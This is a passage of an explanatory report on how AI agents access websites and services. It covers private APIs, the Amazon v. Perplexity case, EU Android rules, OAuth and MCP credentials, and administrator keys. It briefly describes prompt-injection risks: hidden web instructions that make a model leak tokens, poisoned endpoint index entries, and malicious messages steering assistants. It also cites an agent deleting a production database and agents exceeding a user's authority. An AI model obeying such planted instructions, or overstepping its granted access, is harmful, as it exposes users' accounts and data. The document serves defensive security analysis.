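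An agent that keeps working after an API changes may be worse than one that stops, because it can report wrong information. Suppose a shop changes a field called "price" so that it no longer includes tax. The shop's page adds the tax before displaying the total, but the agent reports the lower figure. Unbrowse tests known endpoints every six hours and flags those where a field has disappeared or changed type, such as from a number to text. It would miss this change because the field would still be called "price" and contain a number. Unbrowse runs these tests only on endpoints that read data. Testing an endpoint that places orders would mean placing an order.

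Sharing endpoints adds another risk. With a documented API, a developer can get the address from the service itself, but someone could contribute a false entry to a shared index that sends an agent's requests to an attacker's server. Unbrowse checks the form of a new entry but does not yet test its endpoints before publishing it. It lowers the ranking of entries that fail in use, but this would not stop an entry that works properly for a month and then changes. Tham and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

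### Checks in the page and checks on the server

Websites enforce some rules only in the page itself. A page may disable the order button when someone tries to order more than ten items, or require confirmation before deleting a file. A request for eleven items sent directly to the server will succeed unless the server also enforces the limit.

Qlik, which sells software for analysing business data, explains this difference to its customers in *API access control and trust boundaries*. The web pages of Qlik's cloud service use the same APIs that it offers to developers. The pages may hide a delete button to prevent accidents, but Qlik warns that such restrictions are "not security controls". A user with permission to delete an app, Qlik's name for a set of data and charts, can still delete it through the API. The API may also return information that the pages do not display.

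Qlik's Embedded Analytics User role restricts only the web pages and leaves full API access in place. An administrator might assign it to an agent's account to confine the agent to a few charts. This works if the agent can only click through the pages. If the agent has an API key for the same account, it can do everything the account's other permissions allow, because the role hides parts of the web interface without removing those permissions.

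An MCP server does not by itself limit what an agent can access. Qlik states that MCP servers use the same API as any other program and have no sandbox around them. To limit the agent's access, the administrator has to remove permissions from the account or narrow the token's scope.

Qlik's APIs are public, and the company has told its customers which restrictions the server does not enforce. An outside agent using a private API lacks this information. It can learn whether the server enforces a restriction only by sending a request that violates it, and if the server does not check, that request carries out the forbidden action.

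### First-party assistants and outside agents

A service chooses which endpoints to publish and on what terms. Tham and colleagues note that most websites have no public API, and that those with one often require developers to register, get approval and limit how many requests they make in a given period. The service's own assistant need not face these restrictions. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon has an assistant called Rufus, which recommends products and manages shopping carts, and a tool called Buy For Me, which shops across brands from within Amazon's app. Amazon can connect such tools directly to its own data, while an outside agent may have to work out the same facts from a web page, so the company's own assistant can do better even with a weaker model.

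API terms can also restrict what outside developers do with data that a customer wants them to have. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms to forbid outside developers from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also sharply reduced how fast many commercial apps outside its marketplace could read a channel's history. Tools that search a company's chats along with its documents depend on this access.

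If a service offers no suitable API, an outside agent can still use its website in the user's logged-in browser. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether Amazon can forbid this.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the browser on the user's computer.

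Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and it repeated this afterwards. The two companies disagreed over the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser tells a site what software it is. Announcing there that an agent was active would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and Perplexity chose not to do so. Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

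A 2016 case gave Amazon a strong precedent. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, summarises the case, in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. It found that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

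On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on August 4.

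Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is neither. It is a tool, so the court had to decide who had used it to access Amazon's computers. Smith concluded that the user had. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. For this description, Smith relied on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

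The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime for using the Assistant.

The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all, so it did not have to decide whether the user's consent was enough. It left the Power Ventures decision standing, noting that the judges in that case had assumed access. A company that runs the browser on its own servers and connects to Amazon from there might therefore still lose. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could exercise enough control over the Assistant to count as entering Amazon's computers.

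Whether the agent's maker breaks the law may therefore depend on where the browser runs, although this makes little difference to what the agent can do in the customer's account. The ruling concerned an agent that navigated web pages and did not address programs that call a site's private endpoints, even from the user's own computer. Tham and colleagues describe using a site's endpoints without its agreement as a legal grey area.

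### Amazon turns to its terms of use

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Smith noted in the ruling that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that its own servers contradicted.

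Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon shop from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began to block Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the shop then saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

Amazon had few other ways to keep Muse out. Websites traditionally ask bots to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which lists them by name, but compliance is voluntary. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave no name for Amazon to list, and that Amazon could no longer use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

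Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself entered its computers. A contract claim could put customers at risk instead, because the Conditions of Use bind them. Amazon could in principle hold a customer responsible for sending the agent, for instance by closing the account. By late September 2026, an agent's maker had a good defence against a hacking claim if the agent ran in the user's own browser. The courts had not settled whether Amazon's terms could bar such an agent, and Amazon could still try to block it by technical means.

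### Rival assistants on Android

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a binding decision ordering Google to share access to features of its Android phone system that it had kept largely for its own assistant. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android features as its own services have. The Commission had spent the first half of the year working out what this requirement means for AI assistants.

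According to the Commission's Q&A, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, many of which were available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's assistant. The features include waking the assistant with a spoken phrase while the screen is off, searching the data that apps store on the phone, and carrying out tasks in other apps. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device.

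Google will have to open up two ways for assistants to operate other apps, similar to using a website through its API or through a browser. App Functions lets an app's developer offer certain tasks, such as sending a message or creating a note, which an assistant can call directly. Computer Control lets an assistant open the app in a separate virtual window and imitate a user's actions there while the user does something else on the phone. Google had reserved Computer Control for its own services.

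The user and the app's developer both choose which tasks to offer through App Functions, but for Computer Control the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant might therefore place an order in a shop's app even if the shop hasn't offered it any tasks. Amazon objects to assistants doing this on its website.

Google must open the features free of charge in Android 18 by August 1, 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. If Google later adds a function to one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services. The decision can be challenged in court. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that proceedings of this kind cannot lead to fines.

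Google may require an assistant to be certified before opening five of the more sensitive features to it, including both ways of operating apps. Google and independent third parties will check whether the assistant meets standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027, accept applications from May 1 and have each application assessed within four weeks.

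Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticises this scheme because it gives Google back discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. The independent certifiers, the deadline and a ban on adding commercial requirements limit that discretion. But Google will write the terms, and a competitor that fails the check will not get access to the features that make an assistant useful. The draft terms should give the first indication of how much the decision will change.

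### Security, load and accountability

Google objects to the decision mainly on security grounds. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps deep, system-level permissions would bypass safety guardrails and could cause a catastrophe. An assistant that can read a phone's screen and operate its apps could do great harm if a malicious message tricked it, but Gemini reads the same messages and can operate the same apps. The danger is a reason to test how well every assistant resists such tricks, and only a weak reason to trust one because of who made it. The certification scheme provides for such tests, but only for Google's competitors.

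Amazon also made a security argument in court, with little success. Smith found that only one of the risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that it had since dealt with them. Smith's finding concerns one set of evidence at an early stage of a case and does not establish that shopping agents are safe.

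Amazon complained that Meta's agent Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use it without seeing passwords or payment details. Even if that is true, customers have to trust Meta's storage as well as Amazon's, and a theft from either could expose their accounts.

Automated visitors also cost websites money. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) lists higher hosting fees, heavy server use and lost advertising income when no person sees the page. But much of this load comes from programs that copy whole sites to train models. An agent that buys one pair of shoes for one customer may open no more pages than the customer would have. It would probably burden the site less if it could use an API, since data alone is usually cheaper to serve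 than a complete page. Some of the costs that Amazon claimed against Perplexity were for employees' time spent on tools to detect and block Comet, which Amazon would not have needed if it had accepted the agent.

Accountability is perhaps the services' best argument. If a customer's account is emptied or used to order the wrong item, the service needs to know whether the customer, an agent or a thief did it. The service can't investigate properly, or set suitable limits for agents, if agents present themselves as ordinary browsers. Amazon says publicly that outside shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part.

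Those two demands conflict. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a company whose agent is unwelcome has a reason not to identify it. Hiding may not work for long, though. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish every agent they tested from human visitors by traces in its connection and browser, even though some agents got past all the defences in the study. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to detect. A promise not to block agents merely for being agents might lead more of them to identify themselves, but it would require services to give up the choice that Amazon is defending.

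### User choice and competition

The argument for outside agents starts from the customer's own rights. A customer may log in, compare prices and buy, so it seems odd to forbid using a tool to do the same. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant decides for itself how to navigate the shop. The two differ in degree, and the difference matters most for mistakes because, unlike a form-filler, an agent can choose the wrong product.

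Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this harm too abstract to justify an injunction, and doubted that customers would blame Amazon much for the failings of a tool they had chosen. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Some shoppers may want these recommendations, but others may use an agent to avoid them. Amazon also has a commercial interest in what shoppers see.

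Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits an agent that acts as a storefront and takes orders from the public, but it fits less well when customers use an agent to do what they could do by hand with their existing accounts. That is closer to asking a friend to collect the meal.

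Other industries have a stake in how the courts rule. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

The competition argument is strongest where users cannot easily switch. Someone who dislikes a shop's rules can try another shop, but changing a phone's operating system usually means buying a new phone. If only Google's assistant can operate the apps on an Android phone, users may never get to try a better assistant from another company. This supports a duty to share for a few very large platforms. It gives much less support to a general right to use any company's private API, which would oblige even small firms to keep their internal endpoints stable for outside developers. The European decision creates no such right, because it covers only features that Android controls.

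A user's consent also doesn't cover other people. Someone who lets an assistant read a chat shares the other person's messages without that person's consent. The same is true of a service's own assistant, so this is a reason to restrict what any assistant may read.

Services could address several of these concerns by offering outside agents a public API with tokens that grant limited permissions. The agent would not need the customer's password, the service could identify which requests came from an agent, and the customer could allow the agent to compare prices but not to buy. A shop that would rather have no outside agents would not benefit from this arrangement.

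## How credentials carry authority to an agent

A customer who wants an agent to compare prices can give it a token or a password, or let it work in a browser where the customer is already logged in. These credentials differ in whose authority they carry, how long they last, how finely their owner can limit them, and what the service's log records when the agent acts.

### Kinds of credential

The table gives the usual case for each kind. Services vary, especially in how much they log.

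| Credential | Whose authority it carries | How long it lasts | How finely the owner can limit it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The logged-in user's | Minutes to months | Hardly at all | The user |
| Password | The user's | Until someone changes it | Not at all | A new login by the user |
| API key | An account's or project's | Often until someone revokes it | From not at all to single operations | The key or its account |
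| Personal access token | That of the user who created it | Days to no limit | By operation, sometimes by resource | The user, sometimes with the token |
| OAuth access token | That of the user who consented | Minutes to hours, often renewable | By scope | The user and the application |
| Service account | The account's own | Until an administrator closes it | By the account's permissions | The account, but not who asked |
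| Agent's own identity | The agent's, alone or combined with a user's | Short-lived tokens under a lasting identity | By agent, and by user if combined | The agent, and the user if the service records both |

Cookies and passwords were designed for people, and a website lets whoever presents one do everything the account's owner may do. A password carries slightly more authority than a cookie, because its holder can start new sessions and may be able to change the password. A cookie expires, and the site may ask for the password again before allowing a drastic change.

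An API key is a long random string that a program sends instead of logging in. If several programs share one key, the log can't show which of them made a request. Some API keys override the limits on individual users.

Users create personal access tokens for their own scripts. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, such a token becomes inactive when its owner loses access to the resource, so an employee's departure can disable agents that use the employee's token. This is good for security but causes problems if the company relies on one of those agents every night.

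Companies often create a service account for such jobs, which belongs to a program and keeps working after employees leave. The account's log entries don't name the person who asked for the work, so a company that wants to know has to keep its own record of requests.

*Compare AI agent resource types*, customer guidance from the identity software company Okta, rates the security of API tokens and passwords as low, OAuth tokens as medium, and only Cross App Access, a protocol that Okta itself promotes, as high. Okta has a commercial interest in that top rating, but there are good reasons to rate OAuth tokens above API tokens and passwords, since OAuth tokens usually expire sooner and carry scopes.

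### One delegation, from consent to call

OAuth is an open standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on their behalf at a service without giving it their password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses a draft of the newest version, OAuth 2.1. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a contract in a company's document store, which the assistant reaches through an MCP server. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the client in this delegation is the assistant's ordinary software, not the model.

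1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses, names the scope that the request needs, such as reading files, and says where to find the authorisation server, the program that logs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably with a web address that leads to a document containing the client's name and its permitted return addresses.
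3. The client generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it. It then opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser and passes along the fingerprint, the scope, a return address and the address of the MCP server.
4. The user logs in and sees a page asking whether the assistant may read files. The password goes only to the authorisation server.
5. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with a code that should work only once.
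6. The client sends the code and the random secret to the authorisation server. If the secret matches the fingerprint, the server issues an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request, now with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this particular MCP server, and that it covers reading files. It then runs the search and returns the contract.

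Checking the secret against the fingerprint, known as PKCE, prevents anyone who intercepts the code on its way back from using it without the secret.

If the user later asks the assistant to correct the contract, the server refuses again and names the scope for writing files. The client then asks the user to consent again. The specification recommends that the client request the old scopes along with the new one, so that the assistant can still read files. A token therefore tends to gain scopes over a long session, and no step in this procedure removes them. A client may also start with more scopes than it needs, because it should request every scope on the server's published list if the server doesn't specify which one a request requires. That list is supposed to contain only the basic scopes.

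The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without the user being present. This lets an agent keep working overnight, but anyone who steals the refresh token may also keep access long after the current access token expires.

An MCP server often connects to another service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server for Notion, a note-taking service. The server has to obtain its own Notion token, through another round of OAuth, before it can read the user's notes. The protocol forbids it to pass the client's token on to Notion, because if several services accepted the same token, any of them could use it to impersonate the client at the others.

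The user depends on the MCP server to enforce the limits they set on the assistant. The user may have allowed the assistant only to read, while the server's Notion token also permits writing. Notion receives only that token, so it cannot enforce the narrower limit.

### Bearer tokens and secret storage

The access tokens in this procedure are bearer tokens, which means the service checks that a token is genuine but not who sent it. A thief with a copy can therefore do everything the agent could, and the log will attribute the thief's actions to the user and the assistant. Some services reduce this risk by tying a token to a cryptographic key and requiring the sender to prove it holds that key.

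To limit the damage from misused tokens, the Model Context Protocol requires that a token for one MCP server not work at another. It also bars clients from putting tokens in web addresses, since browsers and servers routinely save addresses in their histories and logs.

A model can also leak tokens in its output if its instructions contain them, as they did in Song and colleagues' experiment. A model that can read a token can repeat it in an answer, a file or a web form, and a web page may contain a hidden instruction to do so. Saved conversations may also preserve the token.

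A safer arrangement puts a proxy between the agent and the service. The agent sends the proxy a request, such as to list a project's issues, without a credential. The proxy checks the request against its rules, fetches the token from a vault (a program that stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs), adds it to the request and forwards it. The model receives the list of issues but never the token.

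Parkinson and colleagues propose that a trusted component issue a short-lived credential to the tool server rather than to the model that plans the work. Project Navi, a small company, has proposed a related design for agents that write software, with the agent in one container, a hardened broker in a second, and the program that holds the privileges in a third.

Hiding a token from an agent behind a proxy prevents theft but not misuse. If the proxy forwards every request, a manipulated agent can delete a project without ever seeing the token that permits it, so much of the benefit depends on which requests the proxy blocks. Even a proxy that blocks nothing helps, because an attacker loses access once the agent stops running, whereas a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

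Encrypting a secret doesn't determine who can use it. A developer can store a personal token as an encrypted secret in a shared GitHub project so that the project's automated jobs can use it. Other maintainers of the project can then write a job that uses the token and acts as that developer.

### Two tokens for one GitHub task

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a GitHub assistant needs two read-only tools on one repository, but a classic token with the repo scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user works with 50 repositories, so if all 40 tools worked in each of them, the token would allow 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The true total is lower because some tools don't act on a single repository, but it still far exceeds the two combinations the task needs.

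When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it explained that the repo scope on classic tokens gives broad access to all data in private repositories, and that classic tokens can last forever. The repo scope also combines reading with writing, and the user can't choose a narrower one, so a user who only wants an agent to read a private repository has to let it write there too.

A fine-grained token covers resources belonging to one user or organisation, and its creator can limit it to particular permissions within a repository, such as reading issues but not code. But it always includes read access to every public repository on GitHub, so the assistant can still read a malicious message in a public project. A narrow token may also last indefinitely unless the organisation has set a maximum lifetime.

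GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they work, but users can't use them to contribute to a public project unless its owner has made them a member. Such outside contributions are routine in open-source software. A fine-grained token also can't cover two organisations at once, and outside collaborators can't use one on an organisation's repositories. An organisation may also require an administrator to approve each token, which can read only public resources until then. Some users of classic tokens therefore have little choice, while others probably find it easier to create one token that works everywhere.

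For long-lived integrations and work on behalf of an organisation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which is a registered application with its own permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that the app's tokens expire after one hour and can be limited to named repositories and permissions. The expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but an hour is long enough to copy a repository.

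### How deployed MCP servers authenticate

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026 and confirmed 640. Of the 414 that received the full set of security tests, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, so this figure is not the rate of unauthenticated servers, although Padilla's discussion describes it that way at one point. Only one of Padilla's four scans counted the servers that required no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Fixed tokens can be poor protection, though. Among the servers whose flaws Padilla reported, the tokens were often predictable or empty.

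The sample also favoured unprotected servers. Padilla tested only servers that were reachable without authentication and left out those that rejected every probe, as a well-protected server would. The 91.8% therefore can't serve as an estimate for MCP servers in general.

Zhou and colleagues had published a broader count in May. They found 28,715 candidate addresses through two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. About 70% therefore lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's figure. The two studies used different search methods and selection rules, so the gap doesn't mean that security got worse between them.

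Both studies found many servers without authentication, and the protocol's history helps explain why. Its designers were first thinking of servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system already separates one user's programs from another's. The original version, from November 2024, set no authentication requirements for remote servers. A March 2025 revision added OAuth, and later revisions changed the details several times. According to Padilla, the standard way of starting a new project still produces a server without authentication unless the developer adds it.

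A server that offers public information, such as train timetables or a software manual, doesn't need a login. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database that its owner had exposed by accident. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

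The most important thing about an open server is the credential it holds for the systems behind it. The customer database was at risk because the MCP server could query it for anyone who asked. Requiring a login doesn't fully solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues cite research finding that MCP servers commonly reuse a saved authorisation for later calls without checking who is calling, so one user may gain another's access.

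Across the 640 servers, Padilla also found 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands and required no credential. But Padilla identified these tools mainly by their names and descriptions and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so some may run in a sandbox where they could do little damage.

Neither study covers servers on users' own machines or inside company networks, which may well be the majority. Both also count each server once, however many users it has. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later, which suggests that many were experiments. The studies show that thousands of MCP servers accept requests from anyone and that some of them shouldn't, but not how often an agent in ordinary use connects to one.

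### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw involved dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with an authorisation server and receive an identifier. Of the 119 servers, 114 let an anonymous program register any return address.

An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with a return address on the attacker's own server, then sending the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in and agrees, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the procedure and so knows the random secret. The victim might notice an unfamiliar return address on the consent page, but 72 of the servers had consent pages that didn't show it.

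PKCE was often optional. On 81 servers, a client could leave it out or switch to a weak form in which the fingerprint is the secret itself. Anyone who intercepted a code on its way to an honest client might then be able to use it.

The finding that every tested server had a flaw is weaker evidence about MCP in general than it appears. The researchers could automate their tests only on servers with dynamic registration, so they chose from the 1,118 that offered it, out of 2,428 with OAuth. They had to drop 316 of these because strict company access controls blocked access, and those servers may have been among the safest. Open registration is also partly a design choice, since it lets a new assistant connect without manual setup. An attacker still has to persuade a user to approve the request.

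Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed in controlled conditions that some could lead to account takeover. A user can't tell from a proper login page and consent screen whether the server behind them has made these checks.

### The user's authority or the agent's own

In all these OAuth examples, the agent borrows a user's authority. Suppose instead that a company gives its support agent its own identity, with permission to read support tickets and invoices. An intern who may read only tickets asks the agent for an invoice. The invoicing system receives a request from an agent with the right permission and returns the invoice. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

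Under delegation, a support agent used by an intern can read only what the intern can. But if the finance director uses the same agent, it can by default also read the payroll, which a support agent has no reason to see.

A service can avoid both problems by checking the agent and the user together. The agent can then use only the permissions that both hold. It can access tickets for the intern, and tickets and invoices for the director, but it can't access the payroll for anyone. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) recommends this combination, in which an agent has its own identity rather than impersonating its user, but acts only while a user has delegated authority to it. The log can then show which agent acted and for whom.

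This rule is hard to apply to an agent that no particular person has asked to act, such as one that watches for server failures at night. The company could name a responsible employee as the delegating user, but the agent would lose its authority if that employee left. A separate identity with a short list of permissions is probably better for such work. Industry guidance recommends a separate identity and a specific scope for every agent, but Parkinson and colleagues note that this is often hard to do for general-purpose agents, whose needs change from task to task.

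Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent working for a developer asks a ticketing agent to file a report. The ticketing system should be able to determine that the developer is ultimately responsible and that the coding agent passed on only part of its authority. OAuth's token exchange extension allows a new token to name both the user and the agent acting for that user. But every handover requires another token, and Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change. They propose that the service look up the delegation at each request and check conditions such as whether an employee's mail agent is still inside the company network. This could withdraw authority sooner, but every service would need access to an up-to-date record of who has delegated what.

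Surapani and colleagues judge such arrangements by whether a company can trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three from start to finish.

Companies are also shifting consent from individual employees to administrators. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection to an MCP server once for a whole organisation. Employees then get access through their existing groups, and the connection is ready when they first log in. Central control makes it easier to block an unsafe server and to withdraw access when somebody leaves. It also means employees may never see a consent page listing what the agent can reach.

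### Standards for agent identity

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol tightened its authorisation rules. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the revision clarified how established OAuth practice applies when one client deals with many servers and authorisation servers, but introduced no new concepts. Such a client might, for example, be tricked into sending a code from a legitimate authorisation server to a malicious one. The client must now record which authorisation server should respond and compare that with the name in the response. However, authorisation servers don't yet have to include their names, and if a server has never indicated that it will, the client proceeds without the check. A later revision should close this gap.

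The revision also forbids clients from taking the credentials that identify them to one authorisation server and reusing them at another (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). It deprecates dynamic registration, the source of the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' study, in favour of the published document in step 2 above. Servers may keep dynamic registration for older systems, so the flaw could persist for years.

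Authorisation is still optional under the protocol, and each server's developer defines that server's scopes. One server might let a user approve read access to a single folder, while another offers only full access to every file. Even a client that follows the protocol perfectly can't request a narrower scope than the server has defined.

Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth that tells an application who has logged in. Zhou and colleagues report that the foundation considers delegation from one agent to another, with less authority passed on each time, an unsolved problem. The foundation also found no standard mechanism for agents that work across services.

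In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, research on agent authentication and identity is one of the initiative's main areas of work. The same month, another part of NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth and OpenID Connect, as well as SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems.

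Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to connect an agent's action to the person who approved it. Agencies and companies can already buy products sold as solutions to these problems, but the questions suggest that NIST considered none of the answers settled.

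The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November 10 talk on the feedback and NIST's next steps. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples. At first, the project will cover only agents inside organisations, where the same company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a possible later phase, so the guide would not cover how a shop can recognise a customer's shopping agent.

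## Administrator access: what it adds and what it risks

Inside a company, giving an agent an administrator's key is often the quickest way to connect it to a service. The agent can then work on everyone's data and change settings, and its builder has only one credential to manage. But the key also bypasses checks that would otherwise stop many of the agent's mistakes.

### Why builders use administrator keys

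Suppose a company with 300 employees wants an assistant that answers questions from its files, calendars and customer records. Delegated access requires every employee to log in to each service and consent, and the assistant's software has to store the resulting tokens, renew them, and handle any that stop working. With administrator keys, a developer pastes one key per service into a settings file, and the assistant works for everybody, including people who join later.

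Some tasks also need authority that ordinary users lack. A salesperson who can see only some customers' records can't list every customer whose payment failed this week. Most employees can't open an account for a new colleague, change who can read a folder, or transfer a departed employee's files to a successor.

Services also refuse an administrator's requests less often. When a service rejects an agent's token with narrow permissions halfway through a task, the agent has to wait for a person or find another way. Archit Lohokare, who runs the security company AppViewX, says builders tend to grant broad access at the start so that the agent won't stall later (Tom Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). The habit predates agents, and Dark Reading describes services that request every permission they might ever use to avoid asking again.

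Will Madden works for Prisma, which makes database management tools. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), he admits that many developers give agents the credentials to a production database, the live one that customers depend on. They know this is bad practice but do it because it is convenient, especially on small projects.

Administrator access is convenient from the first day, but its drawbacks appear only when something goes wrong. The experiments that compared interfaces did not vary the agents' permissions, so it is unclear how much more an agent gets done with administrator access.

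### What the service stops checking

Giving an agent an administrator's key creates the confused deputy problem on the largest scale. The service treats every request from the agent as the administrator's, so the agent answers even an intern's question with authority over all the company's data.

Any check on the intern has to happen in the assistant's own software. A developer can write a program that looks up who is asking and blocks records that person isn't allowed to see, but the company has to copy each service's permission rules into that program and keep them up to date. If the developer instead tells the model to discuss salaries only with managers, the restriction depends on the model following that instruction.

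As with a service account, the log may record that the key read 40 salary files at 10:14 but not that an intern had asked a question. Any record the company keeps of questions comes from the software under investigation.

A mistake can also affect more data with administrator access. Suppose an agent means to delete one customer's closed tickets but leaves out the customer's number. The request still deletes the right tickets if the agent uses that customer's token, but the same request may delete every customer's closed tickets if it uses an administrator's key.

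An administrator's key may also let the agent change the protections themselves, for example by turning off backups or creating a second key. If the agent created a second key, revoking the first would not end its access.

### A database key that bypasses row-level security

PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, has a feature called row-level security that can check permissions row by row. A developer attaches policies to a table, such as one that lets customers read a row only if it contains their own customer number. PostgreSQL then applies that condition to every query a customer sends. If customer 17 asks for all the rows in the invoices table, the database returns only customer 17's invoices, without reporting an error. If customer 17 asks to delete all the rows, the database deletes only those the deletion policy allows.

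PostgreSQL never applies these policies to superusers or to accounts with the BYPASSRLS attribute, and it normally exempts the table's owner too. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for web and phone apps, gives developers one key that respects the policies and another that bypasses them. Developers can put the first key in a public web page if they have set up the policies properly. The second, traditionally named the service_role key, is for the developer's own servers.

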